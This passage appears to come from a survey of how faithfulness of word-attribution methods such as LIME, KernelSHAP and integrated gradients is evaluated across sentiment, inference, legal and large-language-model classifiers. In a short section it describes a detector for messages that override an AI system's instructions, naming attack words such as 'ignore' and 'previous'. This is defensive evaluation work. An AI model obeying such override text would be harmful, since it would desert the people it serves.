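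The order also depends on the task. On AG News, DecompX is again far ahead in comprehensiveness (0.85 with BERT and 0.95 with RoBERTa), but integrated gradients beat LIME on all three models. On SNLI with BERT, integrated gradients lead with 0.71, followed by LIME (0.65), DecompX (0.63) and attention (0.56). There are no DecompX scores for DistilBERT or GPT-2. With DistilBERT, integrated gradients lead on AG News (0.69 against 0.52 for LIME), LIME leads on SNLI (0.72 against 0.66 for integrated gradients), and attention is last on both.

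GPT-2 gives no usable ranking. Its normalised comprehensiveness is 0.62 for both LIME and integrated gradients, and its normalised sufficiency is 0.61 and 0.63 respectively. Removing the top-ranked words thus has about the same effect as removing the bottom-ranked ones, as one would expect from a random ranking. Edin and colleagues suspect that the end-of-text token is the cause, because it may disturb the model when it appears mid-sentence.

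Large differences between models remain after normalisation. On the Yelp reviews, DecompX has a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 on BERT and 0.44 on RoBERTa, both trained on IMDB. The raw scores are 0.63 and 0.29, so normalisation narrows the gap only slightly. Edin and colleagues suggest that the RoBERTa model violates assumptions of most attribution methods, such as that words contribute independently, and call for a study of its internals to check this. Results on the toy models fit this explanation, since exact Shapley values have a normalised comprehensiveness of 1 on $f_3$ but only 0.73 on $f_4$.

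Edin and colleagues expect other metrics to have similar problems. A decision-flip metric gives better scores to models that rely on few words, because removing one or two words is enough to change the label. No scores for "dull" and "lifeless" can satisfy sensitivity-n, since each score would have to be 0 and their sum 0.4.

### Explanations outside the training domain

In one of the eleven studies, *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) compare explanations of the same classifier on different kinds of text. They trained BERT separately on six review datasets, three with two classes (SST, IMDB and Yelp) and three with three classes (Amazon reviews of digital music, pantry goods and musical instruments). They tested each classifier on its own test set and on the other two datasets in its group. They expected explanations to become less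 faithful on unfamiliar kinds of text, just as the classifiers become less accurate.

They used attention, scaled attention, input times gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, along with random scores. Their comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores are averages over rationales of 2%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the text. They normalise both scores as in their work on choosing a method for each text, so higher is better for each. The table shows comprehensiveness for two of the six classifiers.

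| Trained on | Tested on | F1 | Random | Scaled attention | Attention | DeepLIFT | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Yelp | 96.9 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Yelp | SST | 86.8 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Yelp | IMDB | 88.6 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Instruments | Instruments | 71.5 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Instruments | Digital music | 61.3 | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
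| Instruments | Pantry | 68.2 | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

Five methods and twelve pairs of training data and test data from another domain give 60 comparisons for each metric. Comprehensiveness was higher outside the training domain in 41 of them, but sufficiency in only 21. Random scores also became more comprehensive in 10 of the 12 pairs, so Chrysostomou and Aletras call the increases misleading and recommend judging each method by how much better it does than random scores. Measured that way, comprehensiveness was higher outside the training domain in only 21 of the 60 comparisons.

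The critique by Edin and colleagues applies only partly to this study. Each comparison uses the same trained network, so differences between models don't affect it. But the range of reachable scores also varies from text to text, and neither of the study's two precautions fully corrects for this. The output of all four toy models falls from 1 to 0 when every word is removed, so dividing by that fall leaves the scores of 0.75 for $f_1$ and 0.90 for $f_2$ unchanged. Subtracting the random score doesn't remove the gap either. A random order has an average AOPC of 0.625 on both linear models, so the lead over random is 0.125 for $f_1$ and 0.275 for $f_2$, although both explanations are perfect.

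Edin and colleagues tested each of their six sentiment models on its own dataset and two others, which allows a rough check of whether the rise that Chrysostomou and Aletras found is just a product of varying limits. It probably is not. Across the four methods shown, *normalised* comprehensiveness was higher outside the training domain in 35 of 48 comparisons and lower in 8. For DecompX it was higher in all 12, by 0.01 to 0.06. However, most of the differences are small, and the paper reports no spread over seeds. Ordinary classifiers may also react differently to masks in unfamiliar kinds of text, which could raise the scores without making any explanation more faithful.

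The critique hardly affects the ranking of methods in the out-of-domain study, because that study compares them on the same classifier and texts. Scaled attention had the highest score on both metrics in all 18 combinations of training and test data. The scores for input times gradient and integrated gradients never differed by more than 0.02, as expected on BERT with a zero baseline. Edin and colleagues didn't test scaled attention, so neither study shows whether it would beat DecompX or LIME.

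## Agreement with human annotators in inference, sentiment and law

Normalisation makes deletion scores easier to compare across classifiers, but they are still computed on texts with missing words. Comparing a rationale with the words that annotators marked avoids this problem. However, the agreement score depends on the method, the classifier and the annotators, so one can't tell from a low score which of them caused it.

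### Three causes of the same low score

The table gives three ways in which a rationale for "a dull and lifeless film" can get a token F1 of 0.

| Cause | Words the classifier uses | Words the method returns | Words the annotators marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method is bad | dull, lifeless | film | dull, lifeless |
| The classifier relies on the wrong word | film | film | dull, lifeless |
| The annotators marked only some of the evidence | lifeless | lifeless | dull |

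Only a bad method deserves the low score, though a faithful rationale that exposes a faulty classifier is still useful.

*EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) includes a real sentence, "A masterpiece of how not to make a movie", where the classifier is probably the cause of disagreement with human annotators. The sentiment classifier got it wrong, presumably because of "masterpiece". If so, a faithful rationale for the mistake would contain "masterpiece", while someone asked why the sentence is negative would mark "how not to".

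Researchers can narrow down the cause of a low agreement score by changing the attribution method, the classifier or the human marks while keeping the other two fixed. If several methods explain the same classifier and are scored against the same marks, any difference in score comes from the methods, though the method with the higher score isn't necessarily more faithful. If the score goes up when the classifier changes, the old classifier probably relied on words that people consider irrelevant. Having a second annotator mark the same texts shows how much the marks vary.

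Sufficiency measures how much the classifier's probability falls when it sees only the words that humans marked. A large fall may suggest that it needs other words, but *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) found that the sufficiency of human rationales gives only relative information. Good scores did not predict that the rationales would improve classification, and a poor score could also mean that the classifier needs the surrounding words to make sense of the marked ones.

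### Inference in several languages

Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, asked whether the methods that agree best with people are also the most faithful. For natural language inference, they measured agreement with human annotators by mean average precision on e-SNLI, using three BERT classifiers that differ only in their training runs.

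Their faithfulness test relies on the idea that similar inputs should get similar explanations, and uses translations as the similar inputs. The networks were multilingual BERT and XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, each trained on English sentence pairs with three seeds. The test has three steps:

1. Score the words of an English text and of its translation into Bulgarian, German, Spanish or French.
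2. Match the words of the two texts with an alignment program, and add up the scores of all the foreign words that match one English word. The score for "8pm", for example, is the sum of the scores for "20" and "Uhr" in the German text.
3. Compute the rank correlation between the English scores and the scores carried over from the translation, and average it over texts and languages.

The test removes no words from the texts, so it avoids the problem of unfamiliar input. The table shows results for explanations of the predicted class. "Activation" scores a word by its embedding alone.

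| Method | Human agreement (higher is better) | Correlation across languages (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, L2 | 0.653 | 0.566 | 0.316 | 0.264 |
| Plain gradient, mean | 0.653 | 0.568 | 0.308 | 0.259 |
| Gradient × input, L2 | 0.651 | 0.720 | 0.315 | 0.248 |
| Gradient × input, mean | 0.395 | 0.059 | 0.295 | 0.281 |
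| Integrated gradients, L2 | 0.633 | 0.610 | 0.310 | 0.267 |
| Integrated gradients, mean | 0.473 | 0.188 | 0.304 | 0.286 |
| Activation, L2 | 0.437 | 0.697 | 0.311 | 0.321 |
| Occlusion | 0.547 | 0.148 | 0.290 | 0.289 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.522 | 0.228 | 0.291 | 0.279 |
| LIME | 0.407 | 0.042 | 0.297 | 0.289 |

Zaman and Belinkov conclude that different methods are best for human agreement and for faithfulness, but the plain gradient beats gradient times input (L2 norm) on human agreement by only 0.002. Gradient times input has a much higher correlation across languages, so a user who wanted both could use it with the L2 norm and lose almost no human agreement.

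The correlation across languages is also a doubtful measure of faithfulness. Activation has the second-highest correlation, but its scores don't depend on what the classifier does with the embeddings. Its correlation may be high because a word and its translation have embeddings of similar length in a multilingual network. Gradient times input also uses the embedding, which could account for part of its lead over the plain gradient. LIME's correlation of 0.042 may be due more to its settings than to the method. It had only 50 altered texts per explanation, so two runs on the same text might give quite different scores.

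The deletion scores hardly distinguish the methods. Comprehensiveness ranges from 0.278 to 0.316 across all versions, and the spread over seeds for a single network reaches 0.034. Zaman and Belinkov attribute this to noise from unfamiliar texts. They did not score random rankings, so it is unclear whether any method beats chance on these measures.

Two details help explain earlier results. Zaman and Belinkov state that their software takes the absolute value of each gradient component before averaging, a step that seemed to be missing from the Copenhagen paper. They also recommend guided backpropagation with the L2 norm alongside the plain gradient, but the two methods are the same on these networks. Guided backpropagation only changes how gradients pass through ReLU, and BERT and XLM-R use a smooth function called GELU instead, so the two L2 versions have identical scores on all four measures.

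Attribution methods can also explain the loss, which is based on the probability of the correct label, instead of the predicted class. Doing so raised agreement with human annotators by at most 0.002 for the plain gradient and gradient times input. It lowered agreement from 0.547 to 0.476 for occlusion and from 0.522 to 0.460 for Shapley sampling. Computing the loss also requires the correct label, which a user doesn't have for a new text.

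All the methods explained the same classifiers and were scored against the same human marks, so incomplete marks can't explain why gradient times input scores 0.651 with the L2 norm but 0.395 with the mean. The study can't show whether the classifiers relied on the marked words. The human agreement scores come from English-only BERT classifiers and the other three columns from multilingual networks trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't show whether the methods that agree more with annotators are also more faithful on any one classifier.

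### Marks carried into other languages

People had marked words only in the English sentence pairs of e-SNLI. To cover other languages, Zaman and Belinkov built e-XNLI, whose marks come from an attribution method rather than from people. They scored English texts with the plain gradient (L2) on multilingual BERT and kept the words that scored above 0.167, the threshold that gave the best F1 on the human marks in e-SNLI. They then used word alignment to transfer the marks to translations in 14 languages.

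They then ran the same method on the translations and compared its rankings with the transferred marks. The mean average precision ranged from 0.54 for Chinese to 0.93 for Thai. It was exactly 1 for English, where the method was compared with itself. The high score for Thai is odd, because Thai had the lowest correlation with English in the faithfulness test (0.14, averaged over all methods).

Zaman and Belinkov, together with a colleague, also checked the automatic marks in e-XNLI for 30 sentence pairs in each of four languages and corrected them. The F1 between the automatic and corrected marks was 0.68 for Arabic, 0.74 for Turkish, 0.79 for English and 0.85 for Russian. People who correct existing marks may leave doubtful ones in place, so marks made from scratch would probably agree less with the automatic ones. Comparing methods on e-XNLI would also favor the plain gradient, because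 it produced the automatic marks. Zaman and Belinkov advise caution with the dataset.

### Network size and sentiment

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI Techniques for Encoder-Based Language Models* (Mersha, Yigezu and Kalita, 2025) compared five families of methods on five networks. The families were simple local models (LIME), methods that alter the input (SHAP), gradients (gradient times input and Grad-CAM, which weights a layer's activations by their gradients), LRP, and attention. The networks ranged from TinyBERT, with 14.5 million parameters, to DeBERTa-xlarge, with a reported 1.5 billion. Three machine-learning experts ranked the most important words in 100 IMDB reviews and 100 tweets.

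Their agreement score is unusually strict because a word counts as a match only if the method and the experts give it the same rank. If the experts rank "dull" first and "lifeless" second and the method reverses them, the score is 0, although ordinary average precision would be 1. The table gives the scores for three of the networks.

| Method | Reviews, TinyBERT | Reviews, BERT-base | Reviews, DeBERTa-xlarge | Tweets, TinyBERT | Tweets, BERT-base | Tweets, DeBERTa-xlarge |
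|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| SHAP | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| LRP | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Gradient × input | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Attention | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

LIME agrees best with annotators in every case except tweets with BERT-base, where LRP and SHAP score higher. For every method on both datasets, the scores for BERT-large and XLM-R large fall between those for BERT-base and DeBERTa-xlarge. From BERT-base upwards, agreement rises with model size for LIME, SHAP, Grad-CAM and gradient times input, and falls for LRP and attention. If the only change were that larger models relied more on the words annotators choose, all faithful methods should have improved, so at least part of the change must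 come from the methods.

LIME's highest scores are hard to believe. If the experts ranked five words per review, the best imperfect score would be 0.8, with the first four words right and the last one wrong. To average 0.97, LIME would then have to return the same five words as the experts, in the same order, for at least 85 of the 100 reviews. Even two careful people would struggle to do that on a long review, and Mersha and colleagues don't report how well the three experts agreed with one another.

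If LIME's scores are right, the experts' rankings were complete enough to match, so the annotators can't be the reason for attention's score of 0.07 on the same network. The scores don't show that LIME is faithful, because the study includes no deletion test. It does test consistency, by checking whether networks with different seeds but similar attention weights also get similar explanations. Attention scores 0.9999 on this test because its weights are compared with themselves. The combined ranking that includes this test also contains a copying error, since SHAP has the same combined scores for tweets as for reviews on four networks, although the underlying scores differ.

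Dhaini and colleagues used the EvalxNLP toolkit to compare eight methods on an XLM-R sentiment classifier and the ERASER film reviews. Here a different method, SHAP, agreed best with human marks, while DeepLIFT did best on the soft versions of the deletion grades and integrated gradients gave the most concise explanations. Because these results share one classifier and one set of texts, the comparison between agreement and faithfulness is less confounded than in the multilingual study. But soft grades depend on the size of the attribution scores as well as their order, so DeepLIFT's lead is uncertain evidence of faithfulness. The same difference between agreement and faithfulness would also appear if the classifier relied partly on the wrong words.

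Dhaini and colleagues also asked 20 people to rate the toolkit's usability on a five-point scale, and the average rating was above 3 on every criterion. Participants did not judge whether the rationales matched their own reasons, so the study does not measure agreement with human annotators.

The choice of agreement metric may also affect which method scores best. *Disagreeing Rationales* (2026), a study of hate speech detection, reports a correlation of only 0.01 between the F1 for matching spans and the area under the precision-recall curve, compared with 0.50 between token F1 and the same area.

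### When two lawyers mark the same case

Sentiment is fairly easy to annotate, but legal cases are much harder. In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2023) measured how far two experts in human rights law agree. The experts read the facts of 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. For each article of the human rights convention that the applicant had invoked, they predicted whether the court would find a violation and marked the words that supported their prediction.

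Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Across the 76 case-article pairs, kappa averaged 0.24 and was at most 0.56. One expert marked an average of 485 words per pair and the other 373, out of about 2,764 words per case. At those lengths, a kappa of 0.24 corresponds to a token F1 of roughly one third, so a method that reproduced one expert's marks perfectly would score only about a third against the other's.

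Xu and colleagues trace the experts' disagreement mainly to missing legal context. The experts wanted to know, for example, whether an allegation was the main one or a subsidiary one, and which part of an article it concerned. Xu and colleagues also found low agreement between the classifiers and the experts, even though the classifiers differed in accuracy. Because the experts' marks varied so much, that result alone is weak evidence against either the classifiers or the attribution methods.

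Separate evidence indicates that classifiers contribute to the disagreement with annotators. *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (2022) uses a simple model to find words that predict the outcome for the wrong reasons, then discourages the network from using them during training. The retrained network agreed better with expert marks than the ordinary one on all four tasks. Because the marks had not changed, the improvement suggests that the ordinary network had relied partly on the wrong words.

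Faulty labels could have the same effect. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, found that only 652 of the 3,549 training cases labelled as non-violations in one widely used dataset of the court's decisions are labelled correctly. Most of the others were inadmissible, which means the court never ruled on the alleged violation. A classifier trained on such labels may learn to recognise inadmissible cases. Namazov and colleagues built a corrected dataset, so mislabelling on this scale is unlikely to explain their results.

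### Lawyers as judges of the extracted passages

Namazov and colleagues trained LEGAL-BERT, a BERT model for legal text, to predict whether the court found a violation, and it reached an F1 of 0.77. They then extracted rationales with ISR and MaRC. ISR is Chrysostomou and Aletras's rule for picking a method for each text, which Namazov and colleagues changed to return many continuous passages of at least five tokens.

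MaRC, which Marc Brinner and Sina Zarrieß introduced in 2023, doesn't score words one at a time. It searches for a mask with a value $\lambda_i$ between 0 and 1 for every token. The mask blends the text $x$ with uninformative tokens $b$, such as padding, and its complement does the reverse:

$$\tilde x = \lambda x + (1-\lambda)\,b \qquad\qquad \tilde x^{c} = (1-\lambda)\,x + \lambda b$$

The search minimises

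$$-\mathcal{L}(\tilde x, c) + \mathcal{L}(\tilde x^{c}, c) + \Omega_\lambda + \Omega_\sigma$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the log-probability of the predicted class $c$. The first term favours a selection that is enough for the prediction, and the second favours one whose removal destroys it. $\Omega_\lambda$ keeps the selection short, and $\Omega_\sigma$ encourages each token to share its weight with its neighbours, so that the selection forms passages.

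The next table gives the faithfulness scores. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are normalised so that higher is better for both. The last two rows give the classifier's F1 against the correct labels when given only the rationale and when given only the rest of the input.

| Grade | Random | LIME | Integrated gradients | Attention | Scaled attention | ISR | MaRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
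| Sufficiency (higher is better) | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| F1, rationale only (higher is better) | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| F1, rationale removed (lower is better) | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.44 |

MaRC scores far higher than the other methods on the first two metrics, but its search optimises almost exactly what they measure. ISR has the same advantage only on comprehensiveness. The methods also select different amounts of text. When Namazov and colleagues removed equal shares of each text and retrained the classifier, attention did best and ISR beat MaRC.

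In the human part of the study, one legal expert read the facts of ten cases in which the court had found a violation, five on the right to a fair trial and five on private and family life, and marked the passages that supported the outcome. A second expert then saw only the passages selected by the first expert, ISR and MaRC, and judged whether they supported a violation and were sufficient to infer one. The ISR passages met neither criterion in nine of the ten cases, and the MaRC passages met neither in seven. In an earlier trial on five other cases, four experts judged passages one by one. By majority vote, only 13 of 159 MaRC passages and 8 of 170 ISR passages supported the outcome.

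The main complaint was that the passages were unreadable. Many were dates, nouns without verbs or clauses that broke off before the important fact. The second expert wrote that the ISR passages from one case, *Malayevy v. Russia*, "do not make any sense at all". The human passages were fewer and longer than MaRC's, with 91 of about 44 tokens each against 168 of about 31. The human expert tended to select whole paragraphs and to keep the order of events clear.

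Namazov and colleagues also tested whether language models could replace the second expert. The best model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, reached a kappa of 0.40 with the expert on sufficiency, and that figure is unreliable because its confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 0.71. The human verdicts are also a small sample, from one expert judging 30 sets of passages, but the failures are too frequent to be explained by a few unlucky cases.

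Incomplete marks can't explain these failures, because the second expert judged the passages directly rather than against someone else's marks. Part of the problem is the form of the passages, since a technique could find the right place and still cut the sentence in half. The study can't show whether the rest of the problem comes from the techniques or the classifier. All 25 ISR passages from *Malayevy v. Russia* contain a full stop, and 14 run across the number of a new paragraph. The classifier may use punctuation and paragraph numbers, or the attribution methods behind ISR may favour them, as some gradient methods did on e-SNLI. Removing the paragraph numbers and retraining the classifier would help to settle this, because if the passages still clustered at paragraph breaks, the numbers could not be the reason.

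## Large language models used as classifiers

Nearly all the classifiers discussed so far were networks that researchers trained on labelled texts. A large language model can classify texts from an instruction alone. The user writes a prompt that asks, for example, whether a review is positive or negative, adds the review, and reads the label from the answer. LIME, occlusion and Shapley values still work in principle, since they only require removing words and measuring how a number changes. But the user has to decide which number to explain and which words count as input, and each run takes more computation.

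### Which number to explain

A language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To use the model as a classifier, one assigns each label a token, such as A, B or C, and rescales the probabilities of those tokens so that they add up to 1.

Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, a preprint by an independent researcher, turns Gemma4-8B, a Google model with 8 billion parameters, into a classifier by rescaling the probabilities of the label tokens to sum to 1. The rescaling ignores any probability on other tokens. Suppose the model gives 0.6 to A and 0.2 to B for the full text, but only 0.06 and 0.02 after some words are removed, because it has become more likely to respond that the text makes no sense. After rescaling, the probability of A is 0.75 in both cases, so the removed words get a comprehensiveness of 0.

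Some providers don't return token probabilities. Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, had this problem with ChatGPT, so they asked it to write its confidence as a number between 0 and 1. The answers were mostly round numbers. For "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever", the confidence was 0.90. It was still 0.90 without "ever", fell to 0.80 without "greatest", and stayed at 0.80 as the next two words were removed. Removing a single word left the confidence unchanged for 82.6% of the words under one prompt and 54.5% under another. Occlusion gives those words a score of exactly 0, and a deletion test can't distinguish them either.

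### The instruction is input too

A prompt contains an instruction as well as the text to classify, and studies differ in how they treat the instruction. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, score the tokens of the instruction and the text together, while Delaunay keeps the question fixed and removes words only from the text.

Scoring the words of both the question and the text can distort the results of deletion tests. A sufficiency test that keeps only the top 10% of tokens usually removes most of the question, which may leave the model without the instructions it needs to choose a label. This might be why sufficiency is poor for Qwen-3 8B, one of the models Tropeano and colleagues tested, on SST-2 film-review sentences. Removing LIME's top words lowers the model's confidence by 0.354 on average, and keeping only those words lowers it by 0.367. Keeping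 the question fixed avoids the problem, but the explanation then can't show that the label depended on how the question was worded.

The prompt affects a language model's predictions. ChatGPT classified 92% of 100 film-review sentences correctly when Huang and colleagues asked only for a label, and 80% to 88% when they also asked for an explanation. For the smallest model in Delaunay's audit, reordering the answer options changed 11% of the answers, and asking a second question in the same request changed 12% of the yes/no answers on e-SNLI. For a larger version of the same model, the changes were only 2.9% and 0.2% on a mixed set of texts. Huang and colleagues conclude that changing the prompt in effect changes the model. They therefore compute LIME and occlusion with the same prompt that produced the prediction, including the request for an explanation, even though they discard the explanations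 of the altered texts.

### The cost of hundreds of runs

Delaunay's audit concerns a new kind of model that needs less compute for such runs. TypeSafe AI released Jev, the first "System 1" decision model, in September 2026, and other companies released open models of the same kind within weeks. Given a text and a question with a fixed list of options, these models return a probability for each option in a single forward pass, without generating text. The audit covers five open models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, all adapted from the Qwen3.5 family. The table gives the time for one KernelSHAP explanation with 512 altered texts.

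| Classifier | Time per explanation |
|---|---|
| Fast decision models | 1.3 to 3.2 seconds |
| Gemma4-8B, probability of the next token | about 15 seconds |
| Gemma4-8B, written answer or written reasoning | 4 to 41 minutes |

The first row looks optimistic. In the audit's own speed test, the fastest model answered at most 40 requests per second. At that rate, 512 texts take about 13 seconds, or 7 to 9 seconds if the software skips the 30% to 45% it has already run. Either way, this is still much faster than written answers, which take minutes.

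Huang and colleagues spent about 20 minutes on each LIME explanation of a single sentence, even after cutting the number of altered texts from the software's default of 5,000 to an average of 183. Tropeano and colleagues used more than 6,000 hours of GPU time on only 200 texts per dataset. Using fewer altered texts makes the rationale less reliable. On ten texts, Delaunay compared explanations from 512 and 1,024 altered texts. For the three-way question, the two KernelSHAP versions shared 84% of the top fifth of words, and the two LIME versions shared 77%.

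A gradient needs only one forward and one backward pass, but none of these three studies tests one. Outsiders cannot get gradients from ChatGPT, and Delaunay notes that commercial decision models return only probabilities. Tropeano and colleagues had the weights of all their models but chose LIME and KernelSHAP, partly because LIME had done well in ERASER. The results for BERT may not carry over to large language models. Gradient times input fails on BERT because the network normalises each embedding before its first layer, whereas Llama and Qwen models do not normalise embeddings before the path that carries them to later layers. Edin and colleagues tested integrated gradients on GPT-2, an early model in the same family of designs as Llama and Qwen, but neither integrated gradients nor LIME gave a usable ranking.

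### LIME, KernelSHAP and leave-one-out

Delaunay compared the methods on 100 texts with Tev1-0.8B, a decision model from Together AI and the smallest of the five. Some of the texts are sentence pairs from e-SNLI. The others are artificial notes about emergency patients, and the model has to decide whether each patient needs immediate, urgent or non-urgent care. Each note contains one or two warning signs, such as very low blood pressure, and a third of the notes also contain an alarming but irrelevant sentence, such as one about a worried family. The table gives the results for the questions with three options, with words either deleted or replaced with "[MASK]". The last method in the table is a version of KernelSHAP that works on log-odds, which the next part explains.

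| Texts | Method | Comprehensiveness, deletion (higher is better) | Sufficiency, deletion (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness, placeholder | Sufficiency, placeholder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | Leave-one-out | 0.591 | 0.277 | 0.526 | 0.394 |
| | LIME | 0.663 | 0.289 | 0.577 | 0.388 |
| | KernelSHAP | 0.658 | 0.260 | 0.584 | 0.383 |
| | KernelSHAP, log-odds | 0.664 | 0.287 | 0.598 | 0.402 |
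| | Random | 0.195 | 0.528 | 0.297 | 0.511 |
| Patient notes | Leave-one-out | 0.433 | 0.059 | 0.385 | 0.119 |
| | LIME | 0.464 | −0.022 | 0.406 | 0.094 |
| | KernelSHAP | 0.453 | −0.065 | 0.426 | 0.019 |
| | KernelSHAP, log-odds | 0.446 | −0.053 | 0.400 | 0.045 |
| | Random | 0.056 | 0.393 | 0.111 | 0.394 |

LIME and both versions of KernelSHAP have higher comprehensiveness than leave-one-out everywhere. Delaunay writes that they also have consistently better sufficiency, but in the table leave-one-out beats LIME on e-SNLI under deletion (0.277 against 0.289). Only ordinary KernelSHAP beats leave-one-out on both measures throughout, including on the yes/no questions. Its lead is sometimes tiny, and it needs 512 model runs for a 25-word text, while leave-one-out needs 26.

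The negative sufficiency scores on the patient notes mean that the model is more confident when it sees only the top words than when it sees the full note. Delaunay attributes this to neutral and irrelevant sentences, which dilute the evidence.

Using the placeholder lowers the best comprehensiveness on e-SNLI from 0.664 to 0.598 and raises the random ranking's from 0.195 to 0.297, so the best method's lead over chance shrinks from 0.47 to 0.30. The placeholder apparently disturbs the model wherever it appears. Hase and colleagues found that the mask token was one of the least harmful ways to remove a word on BERT, but that token appears constantly in BERT's pre-training. The Qwen models are trained to predict the next word, and the placeholder is just an unfamiliar string to them. Deletion seems to be the better choice for this kind of model, though the evidence is from one small model.

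Leave-one-out agrees best with the words that people marked. On e-SNLI, at least two of three annotators marked 59% of its top words, compared with 57% for LIME, 56% for KernelSHAP and 22% for random scores. The differences between the three attribution methods are too small to mean much on this many texts. The comparison uses as many top words as people marked, and only texts that the model classified correctly. On the patient notes, 55% of leave-one-out's top words are in the sentences with warning signs, compared with 50% for LIME and 48% for KernelSHAP. Delaunay suggests that deleting the key noun directly breaks the phrase that matters, while Shapley values spread the credit over neighbouring words.

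### Saturated probabilities

Decision models often give probabilities near 0 or 1, which hides the effect of individual words. A classifier adds up evidence and converts the total into a probability with an S-shaped function that is almost flat near 0 and 1. In Delaunay's example, a patient note contains two warning signs and the evidence for "immediate" is 4.5. Removing one sign lowers the evidence to 2.8, a loss of more than a third, but the probability only drops from 0.989 to 0.943. A method that works on probabilities therefore gives the sign a score of 0.046.

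The remedy is to undo the squeezing before computing the scores. The log-odds of a probability $p$ are

$$v = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

which turns 0.989 back into 4.5 and 0.943 back into 2.8. The sign now gets a score of 1.7. Delaunay applies KernelSHAP to $v$ instead of $p$ and calls the result S1-SHAP. Lundberg and Lee's original paper on SHAP already allowed for this. It takes no extra runs, because the software converts the probabilities that it already has. With three options, the log-odds compare the predicted label with the other two combined. Probabilities below 0.0001 or above 0.9999 count as those limits, since the log-odds of 0 and 1 are infinite.

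The change often makes no difference to the rationale. For a note about a patient who "has been seizing continuously" and has very low blood pressure, both versions of KernelSHAP rank "seizing", "emergency", "clammy", "continuously" and "insists" highest, in that order. Both mistakenly include "emergency", which comes from the phrase "emergency department", and "insists", which comes from an irrelevant sentence about a relative.

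Across four models, the log-odds version has significantly higher comprehensiveness than ordinary KernelSHAP when comprehensiveness is measured as the drop in log-odds, but the two don't differ significantly when it is measured as the drop in probability. Ju and colleagues warned about this pattern, in which a method scores best on the metric that most resembles it.

Log-odds clearly improve the choice of words in one case. Clef-Flash-9B, a decision model from Cloudflare, detects messages that try to override an AI system's instructions, and its probabilities are close to 1 when it finds one. Delaunay found that known attack words such as "ignore" and "previous" made up 23% of the top words on log-odds and 9% on probabilities. Leave-one-out, a simpler method, reached 33% with far fewer runs.

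### Rules hidden in the prompt

In another test, Delaunay planted cues in the prompt, whereas Bastings and colleagues had planted them in BERT's training data. The question includes a rule that a note should be classified as immediate if it contains a code word such as "velvet". The note is otherwise harmless. Other versions of the rule require either of two code words, any of three, or both of two. In a further version, the note also contains a decoy that resembles a code word or that the prompt mentions. If the model follows the rule, the words that decide its answer are known. The smallest model followed the rule in 34% of cases and the other four did so in 88% to 97%. The scores count only answers that followed the rule.

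The table gives the share of planted words among the top k words, where k is the number of planted words. It pools the four smaller models.

| Rule | Answers scored | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP | KernelSHAP, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 22 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One code word and a decoy | 24 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both of two | 26 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
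| Either of two | 28 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Any of three | 28 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Leave-one-out has trouble with the last two rules for the same reason that occlusion gives "dull" and "lifeless" a score of 0. When one code word is removed, another still triggers the rule. LIME probably fails because it gives more weight to altered texts that resemble the original, and those usually still contain a code word. A random ranking scores 0.41 on the three-word rule, so LIME is not far above chance there. KernelSHAP finds every planted word on both scales, so log-odds are unnecessary for finding the words, even in the saturated cases.

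These numbers are based on few answers. The published counts add up to 148, including those for a sixth rule that ignores capital letters. Given how often the four models obeyed, there should be about 530, so the scores must come from a subset, and it matters how Delaunay chose it.

Log-odds help with a harder task, which is to find out how the words combine. For two words $i$ and $j$ and a set $S$ of other words, the interaction is

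$$I_{ij}(S) = v(S\cup\{i,j\}) - v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S\cup\{j\}) + v(S)$$

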